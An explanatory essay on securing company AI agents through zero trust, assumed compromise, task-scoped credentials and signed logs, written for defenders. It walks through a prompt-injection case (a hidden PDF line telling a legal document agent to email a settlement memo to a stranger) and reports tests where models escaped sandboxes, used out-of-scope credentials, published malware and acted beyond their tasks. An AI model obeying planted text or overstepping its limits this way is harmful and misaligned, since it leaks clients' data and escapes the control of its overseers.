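# Securing AI agents in companies: assumed compromise, compartmentalisation and tamper-evident logs

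## AI agents in a company, and the zero-trust model they enter

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies give agents credentials and access to internal data so they can read records, query databases, draft and send messages, and change files. Securing an agent means limiting what it can reach and keeping a reliable record of what it did, regardless of what developers have done to make the model behave well. Engineers who work this way assume compromise, which means they design the system as if the agent were already serving an attacker or acting outside its task. They divide the system into compartments, so that control of one part gives no access to the others, and they keep tamper-evident logs, in which an auditor can detect later changes. Most of these practices come from older computer security, particularly the zero-trust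 model, which companies had adopted before they used agents.

### The parts of an agent deployment

A language model on its own only turns text into text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls the software that surrounds the model and supplies what it lacks, chiefly memory and tools, the harness. The harness calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task ends. It usually writes the log as well.

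The choice of harness affects results considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a 50-task programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also relay a preliminary finding from OpenAI that a production harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold, compared with a research set-up. That figure comes from a single evaluation by the developer, but it suggests that a company has to secure the model and harness together.

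*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a small teaching example with invented records. A law firm runs a document agent that may read one matter folder (the papers on one client's case), summarise it and email documents. The task involves one outside counsel, a lawyer at another firm. The model writes the summary and proposes each action. The harness offers it two tools, one for reading files and one for sending email. The folder is the main data source. Memory is whatever the harness keeps between model calls, such as notes on the documents already covered. The credentials are the secret keys or tokens with which the harness proves to the document store and the mail system that a request comes from this agent.

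Suppose a lawyer named Alvarez asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the summary to outside counsel. The harness assembles a prompt from the firm's standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and Alvarez's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns text in an agreed format that names the file-reading tool and a document. The harness parses the text, checks the tool call against its rules, fetches the document with the agent's credential and adds the contents to the next prompt. After several rounds, the model produces the summary and returns a call to the email tool with counsel's address and the attachment filled in. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reduces the harness's role to two functions. One determines what the model sees, and the other turns the model's output into an operation, which the harness can also block or hold for confirmation.

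The email also needs a person's approval, which the firm's policy requires for any external message with an attachment. An authorisation server, separate from the agent, issues a grant, a recorded permission for stated actions during a stated time. At 10:02:11 in Zhao's sample records, Alvarez approves a grant for this recipient and this exact attachment. The agent logs the email at 10:02:14. The mail gateway, a server that every external email must pass through, logs the delivery one second later.

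A line in the standing instructions such as "email only outside counsel" cannot substitute for a permission grant. Gertler and colleagues class such lines as context, which may influence the model's output but enforces nothing. Among the limits that software does enforce, they distinguish the sandbox from the permission model. The sandbox fixes which files, networks and processes the agent can touch at all, while the permission model determines which actions inside that boundary run automatically, which need approval and which the harness refuses. Either can fail while the other holds. An agent can destroy the files in its own workspace even if the sandbox is intact, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

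### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A matter folder contains documents the firm did not write, including letters and reports from the other side. The opposing party could send a PDF with a line of white text on a white page that tells the reader to forward the settlement memo to a certain address. Alvarez would never notice the line, but the harness extracts all the text and puts it in the prompt, and the model may respond by calling the email tool. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in an email, web page, file or tool result as an instruction. The attacker needs only a way to get a document into the folder, not an account at the firm.

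The flaw is hard to remove. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's text as a command. A language model has no such boundary. It receives the firm's instructions and the opponent's PDF as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for suspicious passages, and these measures lower the odds of a successful attack. Blocking known phrases helps little, since attackers can reword them. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely.

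What an attacker gains depends on the agent's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a related incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write there. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own directory permission, with no way to specify which it was using.

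A confused deputy, then, is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The document agent fits the description closely. The opposing party may not open the firm's folder or send mail from the firm's account, and the agent may do both. (The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies use a procurement agent to illustrate the pattern in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint guidance of May 2026.)

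Prompt injection is a way of steering the agent, and the confused deputy is a misuse of authority that may follow, though people often treat the two terms as interchangeable. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy with no AI in it. If an injected sentence only makes a summary more flattering to the other side, the injection has succeeded without using the agent's permission to read or send anything. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy by making the program keep its two authorities separate. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call.

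### Zero trust

For decades companies protected their systems at the edge of the network. Firewalls separated inside from outside, and a user who had logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why this stopped working. Remote staff, cloud services and personal devices left companies without a single edge to defend, and an attacker who got through could move from system to system unhindered. An industry group called the Jericho Forum was already publicising the weakness of trust based on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

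Under zero trust, a company checks each access request against policy and does not trust a request because of its network location. Rose and colleagues define the aim as "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the company treats as already compromised. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs. They compare trust based on network location to an airport, where passengers who clear one checkpoint mix freely in the departure area and are all considered trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects.

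The NIST publication sets out seven tenets, which Rose and colleagues present as ideals that a company may not fully meet. The examples apply them to the law firm.

| Tenet | At the law firm |
|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services count as resources. | The matter folder and the mail system each need protection of their own. |
| The company secures all communication, wherever it originates. | The agent gains nothing from running on a server inside the office. |
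| Access lasts for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. | Permission to read the folder brings no permission to send email. |
| Policy is dynamic and takes account of identity, device state and behaviour. | The firm can refuse an agent version that it has not approved. |
| The company monitors the integrity and security of its assets. | The firm checks that the harness's server has current patches. |
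| Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the company keeps re-evaluating them. | A new kind of request in mid-task can trigger a fresh check. |
| The company collects information about its systems and traffic and uses it to improve security. | Records of past requests help the firm to tighten its rules. |

Two components put the tenets into effect. The policy decision point determines whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and it opens, monitors and closes the connection. NIST divides the decision point further into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by configuring the enforcement point. They communicate over a control plane, a channel logically separate from the one that carries business data, so that ordinary programs cannot reach the engine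 directly. For an AI agent, the enforcement point takes the form of a gateway outside the agent, through which the agent's requests must pass. (The NIST text also uses "agent" for a small program on a laptop that forwards access requests, which has nothing to do with AI.)

When the document agent asks to open the matter folder, the harness sends the request, with the agent's credential, to the gateway in front of the document store. The gateway forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the agent's privileges on file, the known state of the server that runs the harness, the folder's requirements and any reports of current attacks. Some companies require every condition to hold, while others give each factor a weight and set a threshold for the total. If the engine approves, the administrator configures the gateway and issues a credential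 for the session, and the agent can then open the folder. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, the session times out or a security alert comes in. If the agent next asks for another client's folder, the request takes the same route and the engine refuses it, even though the agent proved its identity a moment earlier.

An engine can also use past behaviour. Rose and colleagues imagine an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the account suddenly requests more than 100, an engine that keeps a history can raise an alert, while one that checks each request separately may not, because the employee is allowed to open every record.

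With the opposing party's PDF back in the folder, the agent asks to email the settlement memo to a stranger. It uses a genuine credential, a well-maintained server and a tool it is entitled to use, so whether the email is sent depends on how narrowly the firm wrote its policy and where it enforces it. In Zhao's example, the email tool has no limit on recipients, and the gateway records deliveries without first checking for a grant. The gateway would therefore log the leak without stopping it, which is why Zhao recommends checking the grant there before delivery.

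Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that, even under zero trust, an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. They also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, though they had in mind agents that help administer the security system itself. Specialists now disagree about how much has to change. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls identity-based checks necessary but insufficient for agents, while Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) treats zero trust as a proven foundation whose principles need adapting.

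### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Alvarez's grant covers one exact attachment, so the gateway must be able to recognise that file and tell a genuine grant from a forged one. Three cryptographic tools make such checks possible, and logs use them too.

A hash function turns a file of any ordinary size into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. Under SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" becomes a 64-character string beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop produces a string that begins ef537f25 and has no visible relation to the first. NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same hash. If the gateway hashes the attachment and the result matches the hash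 in the grant, it has the file that Alvarez approved.

A hash contains no secret, however, so an intruder who alters a file can compute a new hash and substitute that as well. A message authentication code prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The version in NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) combines a hash function with a key that sender and receiver share. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a match shows that the message is unaltered and came from someone who holds the key. But because both sides hold the key, either could have produced the code, and an outsider settling a dispute between them cannot tell which did.

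Digital signatures use a pair of keys instead. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key, but nobody can use that key to make a new signature. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts signed records at the top of its four-level scale of integrity, because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Zhao's authorisation server signs each grant, and a gateway needs only the public key to check it. If the two servers shared a secret key, the gateway could also forge grants.

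## What it means to assume that an agent is compromised

The mail gateway checks the signature on a grant so that the delivery of a confidential memo does not depend on the agent behaving well. Assuming compromise means applying the same caution to the whole deployment. The engineer treats every agent output as if an attacker might have written it, and works out what the attacker could do with the agent's credentials, tools and data. At the law firm, an attacker in control of the document agent could read one matter folder and email its contents to anyone. If the firm cannot accept that risk, it changes the design before an attack happens.

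### What the assumption does not claim

An engineer who assumes that an agent is compromised is following a design rule, not predicting that an attacker will take over that particular agent. Architects similarly put fire doors in buildings they do not expect to burn, because nobody can install the doors during a fire. Assuming compromise can be worthwhile even when the yearly risk to one agent is low.

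Assuming compromise does not imply that the model is malicious either. A model that obeys a hidden line in a PDF has mistaken whose instructions count, and a model whose credential has been stolen has done nothing wrong. Even when models go beyond their tasks, the evidence so far mostly suggests that they are trying too hard to complete them. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 flagged unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judged that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal. The model's motive hardly matters for the design, since a leaked settlement memo does the same harm regardless.

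Prevention is still useful under this assumption. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of Progent, a defence that sits outside the model and applies a policy to its tool calls. In the most vulnerable of three applications, injections succeeded 58% of the time without a defence. With Progent, the average success rate across the three was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for one designed to get around it. The second attack was a single hand-written template, so a better one might succeed more often. Even so, a company that dropped such a defence because it was imperfect would suffer many more compromises. The assumption of compromise is for the attacks that prevention doesn't stop.

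### Four routes to a compromised agent

An attacker can inject instructions into what the agent reads, as in the opposing party's PDF, or steal the agent's credentials and act without it. A thief who copies the document agent's token from the harness's server can open the matter folder from another computer. Training the model would not prevent this, and the access would not appear in the harness's log because it did not go through the harness. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, describes attacks of this kind on LangFlow, a product for building agents and AI workflows. The attackers broke in through software flaws, collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and tried to move on to other systems.

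A third route is a corrupted tool or dependency, meaning outside software that the agent relies on. Suppose the firm's email tool uses a package that a stranger maintains, and an update adds code that copies every attachment to another address. The memo would leak even if the model picked the right recipient and Alvarez approved the right file. Such a package can spread quickly. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic, reviewing its own test runs, found a case where Mythos 5 had published malware to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. Within an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

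Finally, the model may exceed its task with no attacker involved. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a mild case at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. An agent there helped engineers respond to outages and could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before any engineer had arrived, then asked a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, but nobody had asked the agent to arrange it.

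Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the task was a hacking exercise. That rate is therefore weak evidence about an agent that summarises legal files. After four similar incidents in other tests, Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

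Training a model to resist injection and respect its limits addresses two of these routes. It does not protect against a copied token or a poisoned package, so the company would need to plan for a compromised agent even if the model behaved perfectly.

### The limits of prevention

The case for assuming that an agent is compromised is that nobody can reliably prevent compromise, it may go unnoticed at first, and the damage depends on design choices made beforehand.

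Prompt injection is the best-studied test of the first premise, and its success rate has varied widely. By mid-2025 the leading models resisted the fixed injections in early benchmarks. That autumn, researchers raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90% with adaptive attacks, which revise the injected text according to the model's response. A year later, injections from a public contest for human attackers worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

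Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether the newest models were still vulnerable to prompt injection. They built 100 scenarios in which a user asks for one thing, such as a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the model do something unrelated, such as record a particular blood-pressure reading. The attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked, had up to 320 tries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the attack.

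| Model under attack | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

All the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used older Flash models as attackers instead, those models almost never got past Argon within 150 tries. A model's resistance can therefore fall when better attackers appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

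These rates probably exaggerate the danger to a finished product. The injected goals were harmless, so a model's reluctance to do harm gave it no protection, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents and found that fixed injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% for Kimi K2. But the attacker's goal made a difference, and the rate for Sonnet 5 was 7.90% when the goal was to change something in an application rather than just produce a false answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a human contest in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action at rates of only 1–3%. Even rates this low can be enough for a patient attacker, because sending another document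 takes almost no effort.

The harness, the gateway and the tools have the same kinds of flaws as other software, and AI has made such flaws much easier to find. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), an article for the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a second count of 97,664, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained steady at about 1.4%.

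Other counts show a smaller rise in exploited flaws than the doubling that a steady share of published flaws would imply. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations may now register flaws, which would raise only the count of published flaws. The surge in published flaws is therefore weak evidence that attacks have doubled. The timing of exploitation matters more for prevention. Of the 495 flaws that Garrity added to VulnCheck's exploited list in the first half of 2026, 23.43% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so even a company that patched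 every flaw the moment it became public would have been too late for those.

The most direct evidence of models exceeding their tasks comes from tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) both describe one such test, with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 3.3% for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

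*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic test that distinguishes reaching outside a sandbox from misusing what is there. The test gave models routine work in weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a credential, just beyond the boundary. According to Faisal, the newest models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found, in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6–1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. Stating the sandbox's rules plainly in the instructions cut reaching outside by 68–96%, which again supports prevention.

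Neither test measures how often escapes happen in real use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models and switched off the safeguards of its finished products. Part of the improvement seen in the low rates for Mythos 5.2 may also come from models recognising a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of transcripts from a separate set of audits, the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape something it did. Anthropic has given little indication of how much that changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. On this evidence the first premise holds, though for the best recent models it now rests on small failure rates and determined attackers rather than on attacks that succeed easily.

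### How long a compromise can go unnoticed

The second premise is that late discovery can happen, not that it always does, so a few clear cases are enough to support it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one. In four security tests built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. The discovery took about seven months even though Anthropic had complete records and, by its own account, the models had never tried to hide what they did.

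Companies have had similar trouble with people. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report that puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 67 days, where an insider is someone with legitimate access. The comparison is loose, because containment includes the work that follows discovery and the insiders were human. But an agent can read a whole folder in seconds, so even an hour's delay in detection may be enough for it to do all its damage. Better monitoring can shorten the delay. Clinton thought any unexpected action by the outage agent would surface within minutes, because the company's central security log recorded everything the agent did.

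### Why the damage depends on earlier choices

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker could read, change or trigger after taking over one component. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown because companies keep giving agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

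The outage agent illustrates the third premise. Its designers had let it create documents and post messages, but not edit, delete or contact anything outside the company. They chose these limits before anyone knew that a newer model would recruit a second agent. When it did, the worst result Clinton could foresee was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. If the agent had been allowed to change production directly, it could have acted on its idea in the live service without anyone's approval. Clinton concludes that companies should base limits on an agent's access and actions, not on beliefs about what the current model can do.

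Design can limit the damage a compromised agent does, but cannot eliminate it while the agent still does useful work, because design can remove only the authority that a task does not need. The document agent must be able to email outside counsel, so a compromised version can always send counsel a false summary. Gateways and sandboxes may also have flaws.

### The arithmetic of fifty agents

A small risk for one agent becomes a large one for a company with many. Suppose a firm runs 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and suppose that these events are independent. (The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement.) Each agent has a 98% chance of getting through the year, and the chance that all of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

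1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

The firm thus has a 64% chance of at least one compromise. Halving each agent's risk lowers this only to about 40%. To get it down to 5%, the firm would need to cut each agent's risk twentyfold, to about 0.1%.

With the same numbers, limiting each agent's access greatly reduces the average loss. Suppose the firm keeps 1,000 matter folders. If each agent can open only its own folder, attackers gain one folder a year on average. If every agent can open every folder, a single compromise exposes the whole archive, and the average loss is about 640 folders a year. Even if safer models halved each agent's risk, that average would still be about 400.

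The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that agents are compromised independently. A company's agents often share a model, a harness and many software packages, so one flaw or one effective injection may work against all of them. Kurakin and colleagues found evidence for this by having Gemini 4 Argon, which started with no stored strategies, attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The defending model withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attacker could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next, but in only 5% when the attacker could save and reuse what had worked. An attacker who has compromised one of fifty identical agents has an advantage when attacking the second.

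At the extreme, all fifty agents fail together or not at all. The chance of any compromise in a year is then only 2%, but a compromise affects every agent. In a more realistic case, a shared flaw has a 1% yearly chance of compromising all the agents, and each agent has a separate risk of 1%. Each still faces a total risk of almost 2%. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%, which is lower than the 64% for independent agents. But the chance of all fifty being compromised at once rises from almost zero to at least 1%.

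Sharing software therefore makes both quiet years and disastrous years more likely. A firm that plans only for the loss of one agent at a time assumes that these losses are independent, but its own purchasing decisions may have made that assumption false. It also cannot count on a second agent to catch the first one's errors if both run on the same model and read the same documents.

### The objection of cost

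Separate credentials, gateways and reviews cost money and slow people down, and some achieve little. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission at each step. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. A manager might reasonably ask whether a company should use agents at all if it believes they may be compromised.

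Clinton answers that refusing agents is also risky. Employees who cannot get an approved agent connect one of their own, and the security team then has "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". Telemetry is the stream of records a running system emits about its activity. On this view, a company that refuses agents ends up with agents whose access it doesn't know, and it may first hear of them after an incident. Clinton works for a company that sells agents and gives no figures for how often this happens, so the argument deserves some caution. It also leaves open a middle course, in which a company approves agents for low-risk tasks and blocks unapproved ones on its network. Yet the mechanism is plausible, and it corrects the common error of comparing a controlled agent with no agent, when the alternative may be an uncontrolled one.

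The burden of assuming compromise can also vary with the agent. Clinton's team asks what untrusted content an agent takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how large its blast radius is, and how well the company can observe it. If the agent takes in no untrusted content, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents close to zero and recommends moving quickly. Clinton's own example suggests that this estimate is too low, since the outage agent read only internal logs and messages but still exceeded its task. The episode was harmless because the agent's permissions were narrow. This restriction was little burden to Anthropic, since the agent had never needed wider permissions for its job.

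## Giving an agent its own identity and only the authority its task needs

A company can keep an agent's permissions as narrow as those of Anthropic's outage agent only if its servers can tell the agent apart from the people it works for and from other agents. Security engineers distinguish four things that people tend to lump together as being logged in.

| Notion | What it settles | For the document agent |
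|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is calling | The document agent, not Alvarez or the firm's billing agent |
| Authentication | Proof that the caller is that agent | A signature made with a key that only this agent's harness holds |
| Authorisation | What the caller may do | Read one matter folder and email one outside counsel |
| Delegation | For whom the caller acts | Alvarez, who asked for the summary |

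Giving the harness Alvarez's own password is the quickest way to get the agent working, but it loses all four. The document store records every request as coming from Alvarez. The password doesn't show which program is calling, only that the caller knows it. The agent can open every folder that Alvarez can, including those of other clients. No record shows that Alvarez handed over a task, so the firm cannot later separate the agent's actions from Alvarez's.

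A standing service key, which a program uses in place of a password, is little better. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an antipattern for agents because they work for anyone who holds them, carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. If five of the firm's agents share one key, the document store can't tell them apart, and the key needs enough authority for all their tasks. The store also can't check whether the lawyer behind a request is entitled to the folder. A trainee who isn't allowed to open a folder could ask the agent for a summary of it, which makes the agent a confused deputy without any prompt injection.

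### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers exploited standing credentials at hundreds of companies. The credentials belonged to Drift, a Salesloft product that runs AI chatbots on corporate websites. Salesloft's customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use part of an account in another program without learning the password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request.

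Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's investigators found that the attack involved no flaw in Salesforce itself (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Google analyst said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the attackers had automated the theft (quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*).

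The attackers also wanted access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, according to Paganini (2025) in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*. On 9 August they used Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to Wiz's *compromised salesloft drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

Using OAuth did not prevent the theft. If the intruders took the tokens by June, as McDermott's account suggests, they still had working access more than five weeks later. The stolen set included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain a new access token when the old one expires, so giving only the access tokens a short expiry would not have shut the intruders out. Salesloft could have tied the tokens to a cryptographic key stored elsewhere, and customers could have limited what Drift was allowed to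 read. Salesloft did not ask customers to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the existing tokens, until 20 August, and Krebs on Security notes that its alert did not indicate that they had been stolen.

### A credential for one task

A task-scoped credential gives an agent authority for one piece of work and then expires. For Alvarez's summary it would work as follows.

1. The harness authenticates with the agent's own key and asks the authorisation server for permission to read one matter folder on Alvarez's behalf.
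2. The policy decision point checks that the document agent may do this kind of work, that Alvarez may open this folder, and that the harness is running on an approved server.
3. The authorisation server issues a grant to read that folder for 30 minutes, with a token that represents the grant. The email needs a second grant, which also fixes the arguments of the call: counsel's address and the hash of the attachment.
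4. The gateway compares every call with the grant. It refuses a request for the next folder, and it refuses an email to any other address.
5. The grant expires after 30 minutes. If a security alert comes in sooner, the authorisation server revokes it.

Revocation is harder to enforce than expiry. A gateway can check a token's signature and expiry time locally, but it has to query the server or subscribe to its notices to detect that a grant has been withdrawn. Kasselman and colleagues require systems to stop using cached decisions once such a notice arrives. They also treat short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, because a token that nobody remembers to revoke soon expires anyway.

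Suppose the document agent serves a team with 40 matter folders of 500 documents each. A credential for every folder exposes all 20,000 documents to anyone who steals it. A credential for one folder exposes 500 documents, or 2.5%, and only for the length of the task. If the agent does one half-hour task on each of 250 working days, its task credentials are valid for a total of 125 hours a year. A standing credential is valid for all 8,760 hours, about 70 times as long. A thief who finds a task credential in an old log file can probably do nothing with it, because it will have expired.

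The advantage shrinks if the attacker stays inside the harness, since every new task brings a new credential. Once the agent has worked on all 40 folders, the attacker has had access to all 20,000 documents. The narrow credentials still slow the theft from minutes to weeks, which gives the firm a chance to notice it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity.

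This company's agent already had its own identity, so a separate identity alone would not have prevented the attack. The agencies recommend a central policy decision for each request and, for high-impact actions, just-in-time credentials, which are issued only when needed. If the agent had been authorised only to pay one invoice to one supplier, the attacker could not have used it to rewrite a contract or pay somebody else.

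### The AIMS draft

Companies do not need to invent new protocols for most of this. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combine existing standards in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their draft, now called draft-ietf-wimse-aims and still in progress. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the draft's authors, argues that the necessary standards already exist but still need to be put together.

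The model treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs to prove its identity to other programs. In the July 2026 version, each agent has exactly one identifier, which it keeps for the life of that workload identity. The agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing one, the company can check the agent's software and the server it runs on. Credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. In some credential formats, the agent signs each request with its private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A Drift-style theft would then also require the key, which the company can keep in hardware designed to make copying difficult.

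Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credential. The harness holds the credentials and adds them to requests after the model produces its output. An instruction hidden in the opposing party's PDF may still cause the model to call a tool, but it cannot make the model reveal a credential it never received.

AIMS uses OAuth for delegation. When Alvarez approves access, the authorisation server issues a token with one field for the agent (`client_id`) and one for the person it acts for (`sub`). The document store must check both, so the trainee cannot use the agent to reach a forbidden folder. If a tool consists of several services, it should not pass the agent's token between them. It can instead exchange that token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one operation with its stated details, so a thief who finds one for a £200 payment cannot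 use it to pay £20,000.

Under AIMS, Alvarez's click on a "Send this email?" button in the agent's own interface is not an authorisation. The harness draws the button and reports the click, so an attacker in control of the harness could invent a click, or display counsel's address while sending the memo elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require any such confirmation to be backed by a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. The server could send a request to Alvarez's phone, where Alvarez approves or refuses it outside the agent's reach. The gateway then relies on the server's grant and can ignore the harness's report. This protects the firm only if the phone shows the recipient and the attachment, rather than a general question about whether to let the agent continue.

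The details of mid-task approval remain unsettled. CIBA, the protocol AIMS suggests for the phone request, assumes that the client starts the exchange, so it fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task. At a June 2026 meeting, working-group members debated whether later approvals belong in the application instead, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). In another proposal, the IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), the user confirms a structured description of the operation at the authorisation server, which then issues the token.

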